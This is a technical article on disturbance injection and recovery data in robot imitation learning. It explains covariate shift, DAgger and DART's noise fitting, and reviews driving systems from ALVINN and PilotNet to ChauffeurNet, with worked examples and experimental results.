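# Disturbance injection and recovery data in robot imitation learning: effects on safety and performance

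## Why a cloned policy drifts, and what perturbing the expert adds

Imitation learning trains a robot from examples of a task done well. An expert performs the task, a computer records the expert's observations and actions, and a learning algorithm uses the recordings to produce a policy, which maps observations to actions. The expert, called the "supervisor" in some papers, may be a person at the controls, a conventional controller, or a policy that has already learned the task by other means. Disturbance injection pushes the robot off course during the demonstration, so the expert has to bring it back. The recordings then include recoveries that a smooth demonstration would have left out.

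The recoveries matter because of a weakness in behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from an observation. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. That assumption can fail on a robot because each action affects what the robot observes next. If the gripper closes slightly to one side, the next camera image may show something that no demonstration contained, and the policy's next action is then little better than a guess.

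The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes covariate shift as a mismatch between the data a system encounters in training and the data it encounters at deployment. For a cloned policy, that means the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states its own actions lead to. Over time, this mismatch leads to compounding error. A small error puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, where its next error is likely to be larger, and the robot moves further and further from anything the expert did.

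Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs by itself for T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the policy makes one mistake on average on the expert's states, but by itself it could make 100, which is every step of the run. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with T.

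More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues used a human player's laps to train a controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. Extra laps did not reduce falls per lap, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration showed how to get away from one.

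### DAgger and its costs

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It moves the data collection to the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. That policy runs, mistakes included, while the computer logs the states it visits.
3. For each of those states the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
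4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. This is consistent with the theory, in which DAgger's mistakes grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from the policy's errors within a few steps. Labels are much less useful in states from which even the expert could not recover.

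The expert can optionally take control for a random share of the steps, with the share shrinking each round. In the Mario experiment, where a stage is roughly 4,300 long, halving the share each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suspected that, when the expert stopped after the first round, the early policies filled the data with views of Mario stuck in one place. The gain is small, but it is an early sign that off-course data can be of little use.

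When a kart falls off the track, no harm is done, because the game puts it back in the middle. DAgger is harder to use on real robots. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which proposed fitting injected noise to the robot's own errors, lists three limitations. First, labelling is tedious for people, who must keep supplying actions while the robot carries out different ones. Second, the partly trained policy may take a physical robot into dangerous states; on a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger executed during training earned over 80% less reward than the expert. Third, retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. *Adaptor* (2026), a paper on assisting people who operate robots remotely, repeats the first two complaints and names noise injection as the alternative.

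### A worked example

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show what the disturbance adds. Let x be the robot's offset from the centre of its path and u the correction it applies, with

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

Without correction, any offset grows by a fifth at each step. The system is therefore not open-loop stable, which would require the effect of a small error to fade without feedback from the policy. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which halves the offset at each step.

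Suppose the expert starts every demonstration at x = 0. The offset and the correction then stay at 0 throughout, however many demonstrations are collected. If a learner fits u = −kx to these data, every value of k fits perfectly, even on new demonstrations from the same expert, because each predicts a correction of 0 at x = 0. But if the learned k is 0 and something then moves the robot by 0.01, the offset after 30 steps is 0.01 × 1.2³⁰, or about 2.4. With k = 0.1, the same error still grows about seventeenfold. Only values of k between 0.2 and 2.2 bring the robot back to x = 0.

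We now add an independent random push, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each of the expert's actions. Each push moves the state, and at every step the expert halves the offset left by earlier pushes. The offsets settle into a distribution centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.115. The recordings then contain pairs such as an offset of 0.1 with a correction of −0.07, and an offset of −0.2 with a correction of 0.14. Any one of these pairs is enough to calculate that k is 0.7.

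DAgger would find the same value. But if it started with the k = 0 policy and an offset of 0.01, the offset would grow towards 2.4 while the expert labelled the states visited along the way. An offset of 2.4 is about twenty times the spread that the pushes caused.

The example makes the method look better than it should in one respect, because the expert's rule is a straight line and a single off-centre state is enough to determine the behaviour everywhere else. But a policy that works from camera images needs examples near most of the states it may reach. Coverage is how much of those states the training data represent.

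### What counts as disturbance injection

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define disturbance injection in a way that fits most of the literature. In state x, the expert chooses an action a. The robot executes a + σz, where z is a random draw of bounded size and σ sets the noise level. The disturbed action determines the next state, but the recording pairs x with the clean label a, the action the expert intended. The expert then responds to the effects of the disturbance, and these responses provide the recovery data.

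The label is the expert's action a rather than the executed action a + σz, because a policy that copies the push σz learns something the expert never meant to do. In the linear example, the executed actions are still right on average, because each push is independent of the offset at that moment. But their scatter gives the estimate of k a standard error of roughly 0.16 after 30 steps, whereas clean labels give exactly 0.7. A stronger disturbance would not make the estimate more precise, because it scatters the labels by as much as it spreads the states.

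If a learner fits the executed actions, a sustained push biases its estimate of k, which is worse than adding scatter. Under a constant push of 0.1, the robot comes to rest at x = 0.2, where the expert's correction of −0.14 and the push add up to an executed action of −0.04. Fitting that action gives k = 0.2, the value at which an offset never shrinks, while fitting the clean label at the same state still gives 0.7.

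Zhang and colleagues compared training on executed actions with training on clean labels in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose action components range from −1 to 1. With disturbances of about 0.4 per component, training on the executed actions was catastrophic, while training on clean labels improved performance. They acknowledge that reinforcement-learning theory might favour a noisy policy because it covers a wider range of actions. In imitation, however, the noise adds regression error, which clearly outweighed any such benefit in their test.

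Adding noise to recorded observations is a different operation, although papers often use the same word for it. It happens after the demonstration, so the expert corrects nothing. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) points out that the conventional version keeps the original action target. In the linear example, that would mean changing a recorded x of 0 to 0.1 and leaving the correction at 0. The robot would then learn to do nothing when it is off centre, which is the k = 0 policy. Such noise may still help a policy tolerate imperfect sensors, but the data contain no examples of recovery unless someone also changes the action.

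Researchers also perturb robots at test time, for example by shoving them, to measure how well a finished policy recovers. Such a test would show within a few steps that the k = 0 policy recovers poorly, but it would not fix the policy because it adds nothing to the training data.

Recovery data, the broader term, covers any examples that pair an off-course state with actions leading back to the task, however researchers obtained them. In *InfraVLA* (2026), an initial navigation policy drives until it leaves the demonstrated path, then a supervisor takes over and drives back. Only the return segment goes into the training set. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to recorded expert data and relabels the actions so that they lead back to the expert's behaviour. Neither method disturbs the expert during a demonstration. *Adaptor* uses the same mechanism as disturbance injection, adding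 noise to the supervisor's policy, but does so to simulate the habits of different human operators.

### Success and safety are separate measurements

Action error, the gap between the policy's action and the expert's, is the easiest thing to measure, but the linear example shows that it can be a poor guide to how the policy behaves on its own. With k = 0, it was exactly zero on the demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues therefore split the error that a policy makes on its own run into two parts. The first is its error on the expert's states. The second, their measure of covariate shift, is the difference between that error and its error on the states it reaches by itself. Disturbance injection is meant to reduce the second part. It may leave the first unchanged or raise it slightly, because the learner has more varied states to fit. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), low imitation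 error guarantees success in operation only to the extent that the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets there.

Most robotics papers consequently report task success, the share of runs that reach the goal. This is much closer to what a user cares about, but an average over many starting positions can hide a good deal. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, ran simulated manipulation policies repeatedly from the same starts at different stages of training. Average success could go on rising after the share of starts with at least one success in many attempts had begun to fall. The policies were becoming more dependable where they already worked, and were losing their occasional successes on the harder starts. (Sun and colleagues call that share "coverage", which is a property of the policy and distinct from coverage of the training data.)

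Safety needs to be measured separately from task success. Engineers define a failure set, the states that count as unsafe, such as those in collision, and report how often the robot enters it. The number of falls per lap in the kart experiment is close to such a measure, but task success rates usually are not. When Laskey and colleagues had a robot push objects aside in a crowded cupboard, a run succeeded if the robot identified the target and had a clear path to it, so knocking over a bottle on the way would not have changed the score.

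The success rate and the collision rate can rise together. In an invented example, a policy reaches the goal in 50 of 100 runs, stalls in 46 and collides in 4. After training on recovery data, it can act in states that used to stop it, so it reaches the goal in 70 runs, stalls in 20 and collides in 10. This is an ordinary effect of stalling less, since a stalled robot seldom hits anything. A low collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

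Performance during data collection also matters, because collisions can happen then too. DAgger exposes the robot to its own early mistakes, while disturbance injection exposes it to pushes that the expert may fail to correct in time. Researchers usually measure performance in this phase by the reward or success rate of the demonstrations, which again leaves out contact and near misses unless someone counts them.

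## Driving: shifted cameras, steering noise and synthesised swerves

Researchers who trained cars by imitation soon found that their data lacked examples of recovering from errors, and they could not let a partly trained car leave the road to collect them. The systems they built from 1989 onwards differ mainly in who or what supplies the corrective action.

### ALVINN's shifted road images

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images. He then switched to real ones, with a person driving for about five minutes while the network learned to reproduce their steering from the camera image. But Pomerleau pointed out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that such driving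 contained no recoveries.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he decided against having the driver swerve on purpose to show the network how to recover. Someone would have had to switch learning off each time the driver steered away from the centre and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road as well as back onto it. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

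Software made 14 copies of each camera image, shifted and rotated to imitate the view from a van in a different position. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used shifts of up to 1.25 m and rotations of up to 6°. In a later chapter, he kept the rotations but reduced the maximum shift to 0.6 m.

Nobody had steered from these positions, so a formula had to supply the corrective action. It assumes that the driver is heading for a target point in the centre of the road, at a distance l ahead. If the displaced van drove straight on for that distance, it would miss the target by a sideways distance d. The circular arc that does reach the target has the radius

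r = (l² + d²) / (2d).

On a straight road, a sideways shift s and a rotation θ away from the centre give d = cos θ × (s + l tan θ). On a bend, the formula has one more term, for the arc the driver was following.

Suppose the van travels at 10 m/s and uses a lookahead distance of 20 m, the distance it covers in two seconds. Pomerleau found that a lookahead of two to three seconds worked at all speeds from 5 to 55 mph. If the software shifts the image half a metre to the right without rotating it, d is 0.5 m and the label is a left turn with a radius of about 400 m. If the van also points 2° away from the centre, d grows to 1.2 m and the radius shrinks to 168 m. A 2° rotation without any shift gives a radius of 287 m, so even this small heading error needs a sharper correction than half a metre of drift.

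A shifted view includes a strip of ground that the camera did not capture, and the software at first filled it by smearing the nearest pixels sideways. The length of the smear and the correct steering both depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which is absent from images of a real road. Pomerleau then filled the strip by extending lane markings and road edges along the direction of travel. On 100 real test images, the average steering error fell from 3.5 to 2.2 units, on a scale of 30 units from sharp left to sharp right.

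Pomerleau also compared networks with and without the altered images on 100 m of a paved bicycle path. The network trained only on original images soon drove off the right-hand side. With altered images, the van completed the stretch, on average 29 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 63 cm. A third network also trained on a varied store of 200 earlier examples, which reduced these figures to 3 cm and 15 cm. The training drive ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning that turn. The altered images may therefore have helped mainly by adding variety, which would make the test weaker evidence for recovery data.

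### NVIDIA's side cameras

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues took some of the displaced views from real cameras. Their car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the left and right ones recorded roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were shifted to that side. Software produced all other shifts, and all rotations, from the nearest camera's image. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees, but the team found that these distortions did little harm to training.

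Each altered image was again labelled with a computed correction, the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. The shifts and rotations were random in size, with a standard deviation twice what the team had measured in human drivers.

After training on less than 100 hours of driving, the network steered using only the centre camera. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it was in control about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, there would be one every five minutes. The paper reports no comparison with a network trained without the altered views, so it is unknown how much they contributed to this result.

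*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test with a mobile robot called Husky on a bicycle path. With shifted images but no rotated ones, the robot drove for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that it could not recover from heading errors. Once they added rotated images, it could follow the path. By 2020 the system averaged about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers, but it had also gone through many other improvements.

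Computed labels ignore nearby traffic and vehicle dynamics, limits that neither team's tests would have exposed. In the example above, a half-metre shift at 10 m/s gives a sideways acceleration of 0.25 m/s². At 20 m/s the van's lookahead distance doubles and the turning radius quadruples, so the acceleration is the same. That is comfortable on an empty road, but the formula gives the same correction when a lorry is alongside in the next lane, where a human might steer harder or brake. A car that has really drifted may also still be sliding or have its wheels turned the wrong way, whereas the altered image comes from a car that was driving steadily.

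### Steering noise with a human at the wheel

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained "conditional" policies, which also receive a command, such as to turn left at the next intersection. They started with three cameras, as NVIDIA had, but found the resulting policies "not sufficiently robust". For part of the data collection, they therefore added false steering to the driver's own and let the driver correct the result. This is disturbance injection as defined earlier, with a human as the expert.

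The noise rose and fell in a triangular pulse to imitate a gradual drift, rather than changing randomly at every step. In one recorded sequence, the car drifts right for about a second, and the driver then steers against the drift for another second and a half until the car recovers.

The car receives the sum of the two steering signals, but the policy trains only on the driver's signal, the clean label. The driver needs time to react, so this label is imperfect at the start of a drift. Images recorded in the first second show the car going off course but are paired with little or no corrective steering.

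For the simulated tests, a person drove for two hours in one town of CARLA, an urban driving simulator, with noise injected during about 12 minutes of the driving. The researchers then tested each policy on 50 routes in that town and 50 in a town absent from the training data, with start and goal at least 1 km apart. An episode succeeded if the car reached the goal within a time limit, and an infraction was a collision or a departure from the lane. The researchers repeated the comparison on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, again with two hours of training data. The truck's route had 14 intersections, and the truck results are averages over three runs.

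| Measure | With noisy data | Without noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Success, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Success, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Distance per infraction, training town | 2.34 km | 1.31 km |
| Distance per infraction, new town | 1.18 km | 0.54 km |
| Truck: missed turns | 0% | 24.4% |
| Truck: human interventions per run | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| Truck: time to finish (min:s) | 2:19 | 4:39 |

These are large effects for 12 minutes of data. The improvement in distance per infraction is more convincing because success rose with it. A policy that received no commands drove 5.76 km per infraction in the training town, the best figure of all, but completed only 20% of the episodes. Codevilla and colleagues explain that it was free to take the simpler route at each intersection. Distance per infraction counts collisions and lane departures together, so it does not show how much of the gain came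 from fewer collisions.

The noisy data did not make up for a lack of visual variety. A policy trained on the noisy data but without random changes to brightness, contrast and similar image properties succeeded in 80% of episodes in the training town and in none in the new town.

The better labels took more effort from the human driver. The researchers described driving against strong noise as "quite exhausting", which is one reason to keep it to a small part of the data. Because they used a simulated town and a small truck, they could push the vehicle off course without endangering anyone, which Pomerleau could not have done in traffic.

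### ChauffeurNet's synthesised swerves

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo on about 60 days of recorded driving. The policy takes a top-down map as input instead of camera images. A separate perception system draws the map, which shows the road, the intended route, the traffic lights, other road users as boxes, and the car's own recent positions. The policy predicts the car's path for the next two seconds, and a controller follows it. The map makes perturbation easy, since the software can redraw it with the car somewhere else.

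To create a perturbed example, the software

1. keeps the start and end of a recorded stretch of driving fixed;
2. moves the car's position at the midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis and turns its heading by up to 60°;
3. fits a smooth path through the three points, and rejects it if it bends too sharply;
4. treats the midpoint as the present, so that the swerve becomes the car's past and the return becomes the path to imitate.

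The corrective action therefore comes from curve fitting, and only its end point comes from the human driver. The fitting does not account for obstacles, so some of the paths run through another vehicle or over a kerb. The researchers kept these paths on purpose because the recordings contained no real accidents.

To keep the policy from learning to swerve, Bansal and colleagues gave perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones. They also hid the car's past positions in half of all examples, leaving only the current one. A policy that sees the full history can predict the next movement by continuing the last one. It may learn, for instance, to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and then it will never start slowing down when it drives by itself. A perturbed history adds another shortcut, because in these examples a path that has just bent out of the lane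 always bends back.

The remaining measures change what the policy is trained to do. A collision loss adds up the overlap between the car's predicted position and the positions of other road users. In simplified form, with B the predicted probability that the car occupies a cell of the map and O equal to 1 where another road user is,

collision loss = average over all cells of B × O.

A second loss does the same for areas off the road, and a third penalises predictions that stray sideways from the target path, whatever the speed. On ordinary recordings, the collision loss soon stops having an effect, because once the policy predicts the human's path well, its predicted positions never overlap with anything. The synthesised collisions keep this loss active throughout training.

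But when a fitted path runs through a parked car, the collision loss penalises the model for following the path that the imitation loss trains it to copy. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the imitation loss. They either halved its weight on every example or used "imitation dropout", which switched it off for a random half of the examples.

They then added the ingredients one at a time and tested each version in simulation on 20 variations of each scenario. In the recovery test, the car approached a curve with an offset and a heading error. In the parked-car test, it had to pass a vehicle at the side of a two-way street.

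| Version | Recovered from the offset | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | about half |
| + perturbed examples | half | about half |
| + collision, road and other added losses | half | about half |
| + imitation at half weight | all | about half |
| + imitation dropout instead | all | 10% |

Perturbed examples by themselves taught the car to return to its lane at the lower starting speeds. They did not visibly reduce collisions with the parked car, which fell only when the added losses were combined with imitation dropout. The 10% collision rate includes approaches so fast that the car had little time to go around. Behind a slow car, the version that did best on this test twice tried too aggressively to pass and grazed the edge of the road, and the half-weight version did better.

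Pure imitation drove much worse than the final version, yet it predicted the human's path more accurately on 10,000 examples of normal driving, so choosing between them by prediction error would have selected the wrong policy. The final version also drove a real car, but the researchers did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Perturbation and recovery data in 2025 and 2026

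Current systems still displace the car in recorded scenes, but with much better images. According to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), *SimScale* perturbs the car's path, renders what several cameras would have seen along the new path, and trains on real and simulated data together.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, let the policy drive inside the altered recordings, so that its own errors produce the off-course states. The company behind the work, comma.ai, uses the resulting policies in a driver-assistance system on real roads. The paper's first simulator estimates the depth of every pixel and redraws the scene from wherever the policy has steered. The image errors grow with the displacement, which usually has to stay below 4 m. The policy also used these errors, which indicate the displacement, to predict the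 next action, much as ALVINN used the smear. The other cars follow their recorded paths, even when real drivers would have reacted to a car swerving towards them.

The second simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. The corrective action also comes from a network, which receives a short piece of the real recording from a few seconds later and predicts a path to that point from the car's present position. The researchers report that without this piece of the future, the network does not steer back from a bad state. They also forced the simulated car half a metre sideways over 25 steps, in 1,500 trials. The generated images showed a smaller displacement than commanded, so a policy trained on them could learn milder recoveries than its designers intended.

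In traffic, a recovery must avoid collisions as well as return the car to its lane. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that when SimLingo, an existing driving policy, drove by itself in simulation, its time to collision fell far below any in its training data. The paper uses a form of DAgger in which an expert program runs alongside the policy. The expert generates several paths and speeds, simulates them, and keeps only those that satisfy the driving constraints. This check would presumably reject a fitted curve that passed through a parked car.

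Cars already in use also provide recovery data when a human takes over. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) warns against copying these takeovers directly, since the human may have reacted late or badly. A six-second path that begins before the takeover also mixes the car's own questionable driving with the human's correction, a labelling problem like the one that worried Pomerleau. The method therefore generates altered paths as candidates for a separate scoring step. It leaves the recorded traffic unchanged and does not treat the candidates as physically consistent simulations.

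Training data can contain some recoveries even when developers choose not to add them. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) deliberately uses no synthetic recoveries, but it randomises the car's starting position to vary the routes. Some demonstrations therefore begin slightly off course, and the expert has to correct the error. If the trained policy recovers from an error, that doesn't prove it learned to do so from undisturbed driving alone.

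## DART: noise fitted to the robot's own errors

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) sets the noise level from the robot's own errors. Laskey and colleagues train a first policy, measure how far its actions are from the expert's, and inject noise of about that size into the next demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues, by contrast, chose the size and shape of their steering noise by hand. If the noise is too weak, the demonstrations miss many of the states that the trained robot will reach, and if it is too strong, the expert performs the task badly and spends time on recoveries that the robot will never need.

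### Deriving the noise from the errors

The derivation uses a loss that measures the difference between the robot's action and the expert's in the same state, such as the squared distance between them. The total loss J is the sum of this loss over a run of T steps. The covariate shift, as defined earlier, is the robot's average J on its own runs minus its average J on the expert's runs. DART is designed to shrink this difference by making the expert's runs more like the robot's.

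This requires a measure of how alike the two sets of runs are, for which Laskey and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability of a run under the robot's policy with its probability under the noisy expert's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the robot's runs. The KL divergence is zero if both produce the same runs equally often, and infinite if the robot produces runs that the noisy expert never could. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

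|J on the robot's runs − J on the noisy expert's runs| ≤ T × √(KL / 2).

J lies between 0 and T, so its averages under two distributions of runs can differ by at most T times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL / 2).

The next step is to find the noise that makes the KL divergence as small as possible. The robot and the expert act in the same physical world, so its dynamics cancel out of the ratio and only the probabilities of the actions remain. Minimising the KL divergence then means choosing the noise under which the noisy expert is most likely to take the robot's actions. For one action component and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a robot error of e contributes

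ln σ + e² / (2σ²)

to the quantity to be minimised, apart from a constant. The fraction is large when the noise is too weak to produce the robot's error, while the logarithm grows as the noise spreads over actions that the robot does not take. Their sum is smallest at σ = e. If the robot is always off by 0.2, the best σ is 0.2. Halving σ raises the sum by 0.81 and doubling it raises the sum by 0.32, so noise that is too weak counts as the worse mistake.

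But e should be the error of the final policy, which will be trained on data that the expert has yet to collect with this noise. Laskey and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem. To get around it, they collect the data in rounds and estimate e from the current policy instead of the final one, using the states in the noisy demonstrations instead of the states that the robot would reach. The policy only predicts what it would have done in those states, so, unlike in DAgger, the robot never has to act on its mistakes during data collection.

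For Gaussian noise, the best covariance now has a closed form:

Σ̂ = average over all recorded steps of (r − a)(r − a)ᵀ.

Here a is the action the expert intended and r is the action the current policy predicts in the same state, both column vectors with one entry per action component. The diagonal of Σ̂ contains the mean squared error of each component, and the other entries show which errors tend to occur together. If the actions are discrete, such as left or right, the noise occasionally replaces the expert's action with a different one chosen at random. The best replacement probability is the share of steps on which the policy and the expert disagree.

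### The scale factor and the full loop

Σ̂ may still be a poor estimate of the finished robot's errors, so DART allows for a guess. The number α stands for the total squared error that the engineer expects from the finished robot over a run. Noise with covariance Σ̂ simulates an expected total of T × tr(Σ̂), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. DART rescales the noise to match the guess:

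Σ = α / (T × tr(Σ̂)) × Σ̂.

For example, suppose T = 100 and the action has two components, with an estimated covariance of diag(0.04, 0.01). The typical errors are then 0.2 and 0.1, the trace is 0.05, and the simulated error is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the engineer expects a final error of α = 15, the covariance triples to diag(0.12, 0.03). The standard deviations grow by a factor of √3, to about 0.35 and 0.17, so the noise in the first component is still twice as strong as in the second.

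One reason to scale up the noise is that a robot's errors persist, whereas the injected noise is independent from step to step. In the linear example, a trained robot that always adds 0.1 to the correct action comes to rest at an offset of 0.2. DART would measure an error of 0.1 and inject noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the expert's offsets a standard deviation of only about 0.115. The robot would therefore settle 1.7 standard deviations from the centre of its training data. Tripling the variance of the noise would raise the standard deviation of the offsets to 0.2. In a blog post about DART, Laskey and colleagues say a possible next step is noise that better captures how the robot's errors develop over time. Codevilla's pulses, which imitate a gradual drift, already do this to some extent.

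α can be set to reduce or increase the noise. In his doctoral dissertation, *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Laskey (2018) presents it as a way to reduce the noise, because a policy's errors usually shrink as the data grow. In the experiment with a real robot in a cupboard, he and his colleagues used it to increase the noise, because they expected a policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations to err more on its own runs than on the expert's. Both arguments are reasonable, and the derivation does not show which one applies to a given task.

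The full procedure is as follows:

1. The engineer chooses an initial noise level, which may be zero, and a value or rule for α.
2. The expert gives N demonstrations while the computer adds the noise to the executed actions and records the clean labels.
3. A policy trains on all demonstrations so far.
4. The computer compares the policy's predictions with the expert's actions and calculates Σ̂, preferably on demonstrations kept out of training, because a policy usually fits its own training data too well.
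5. The computer rescales Σ̂ to match α, and the result becomes the noise for the next round.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for K rounds, and the final policy trains on everything.

Step 4 can fail in the linear example. If the initial noise is zero and every demonstration starts at x = 0, the useless policy with k = 0 agrees perfectly with the expert, even on held-out demonstrations. Σ̂ is then zero, and scaling it has no effect, so the next round has no noise either and the policy never improves. Any initial noise above zero would prevent this. Policies that work from camera images nearly always make some errors on the expert's states, so Σ̂ is unlikely to be exactly zero in practice. But DART can still underestimate the noise wherever a policy does well on the expert's path and badly just off it.

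### How much the bound proves

Laskey and colleagues use the KL divergence to argue that injecting noise improves on behaviour cloning. Without noise, the expert takes exactly one action in each state. If the robot deviates from that action even slightly, it produces a run that the expert never could, and the KL divergence is infinite. With Gaussian noise, the expert might take any action, so the KL divergence is finite and therefore smaller.

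The argument is valid but weak. It applies equally to Gaussian noise that is a thousand times too strong, so it gives no reason to fit the noise to the robot's errors. The infinite value also reveals nothing about how badly behaviour cloning performs, because a policy that is off by a hair and a policy that drives into a wall both have it. (Strictly, the robot's own actions must vary a little as well. Gaussian noise gives any single exact action a probability of zero, so the KL divergence remains infinite for a policy that always outputs one exact value.)

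A finite bound can be just as uninformative. The loss over a run cannot exceed T, so the bound only adds information when the KL divergence is below 2. The divergence adds up over the run, so when T is 100 it must average less than 0.02 per step. If a robot's actions vary around a mean that is off by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is about 0.35 per step even with the best-fitting noise, or 35 for the run. The bound then limits the difference in loss to 416, when the largest possible difference is 100.

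The derivation is therefore better read as a way to choose the noise than as a guarantee of performance. Laskey's dissertation adds a proof that noise closer to the ideal covariance gets closer to the best achievable likelihood, but it does not establish how close DART's estimate is to that covariance.

The theory also assumes that the noise does not change the expert's policy. This is a safe assumption for a computer program but, as Laskey and colleagues acknowledge, may not hold for people. A person who feels the robot pull sideways may become more cautious or start to overcorrect. The noise-free labels would then record a different way of doing the task. Later methods address this problem, including *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), which starts from the same bound.

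According to the DART paper, noise offers no improvement if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data to do so, because the policy then visits the same states as the expert and there is no shift to reduce.

### Four simulated walking tasks

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART in the physics simulator MuJoCo, on tasks where a simulated body has to move forward without falling. They used four bodies, Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, whose actions have between 3 and 17 components. The expert was a neural network that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, and the imitating policy was a network of the same design. To make the task harder, they kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. They set α equal to the estimated error, so the noise was not scaled up or down.

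The comparison included behaviour cloning and two versions of DAgger. One retrained the policy after every demonstration. The other, DAgger-B, retrained it only as often as DART did. On Humanoid, this was after the first 50 demonstrations and then after every 25 more.

DART matched the full version of DAgger on all four bodies, while behaviour cloning and DAgger-B did not match it on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computation because it retrained the policy far less often. DAgger-B saved computation in the same way but performed worse, so DART's advantage is that it still performs well with infrequent retraining. The noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection on Humanoid by only 5%, compared with DAgger's shortfall of over 80%.

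These figures come from runs with equal numbers of demonstrations, but not necessarily equal amounts of data, because a demonstration ends when the body falls over. Laskey repeated the comparison in his dissertation with equal numbers of labelled examples. The trained policies performed much as before, but the expert's reward during data collection fell by up to 25% on Half-Cheetah. He suspects that DART made the noise too strong in the early rounds because it had too few examples to estimate it from. The 5% loss on Humanoid is therefore a favourable case, and the loss depends on how much data DART has for estimating the noise.

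#### Does the noise need fitting?

The researchers also tried isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction and ignores the robot's errors. It performed badly, and they took this as evidence that the noise level needs optimising. However, they set its standard deviation to 1 in every action component, so the trace of its covariance equals the number of components, from 3 on Hopper to 17 on Humanoid.

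In a further test, described in the paper's appendix, the researchers drew covariance matrices at random, so that the noise pointed in arbitrary directions, and scaled them to several sizes. On all four bodies, policies trained with a trace of 0.5 had about the same loss as those trained with DART. With a trace of 0.005, or of 5 to 10, the loss could be drastically higher. The isotropic noise had a trace 6 to 34 times as large as that of the random noise that matched DART.

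On these tasks, the size of the noise mattered a great deal, but there is little evidence that its direction did. Laskey and colleagues reply that an engineer rarely knows the right size before training. That is a fair reason to use DART to find the size automatically, without collecting a new set of demonstrations for each candidate, but a weaker reason to estimate a full covariance matrix. Later tests found that well-chosen fixed noise can match DART.

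#### When DAgger does better

DAgger clearly outperformed DART on all four bodies when Laskey replaced the neural network with a linear policy, which could not represent the expert. Such a policy learns its own way of moving, possibly far from the expert's, and needs labels for the states it reaches. DART keeps the demonstrations centred on the expert's behaviour, so they may never include those states. DART works best when the policy can nearly copy the expert but still makes small errors.

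Laskey also doubts that these tasks test imitation well. On Hopper, a policy that looked up the most similar state in a single demonstration and copied its action did as well as the expert, so the robot evidently met hardly any new situations. Discarding most of each demonstration makes the problem harder, but real robots face variation in starting positions and dynamics rather than missing time steps.

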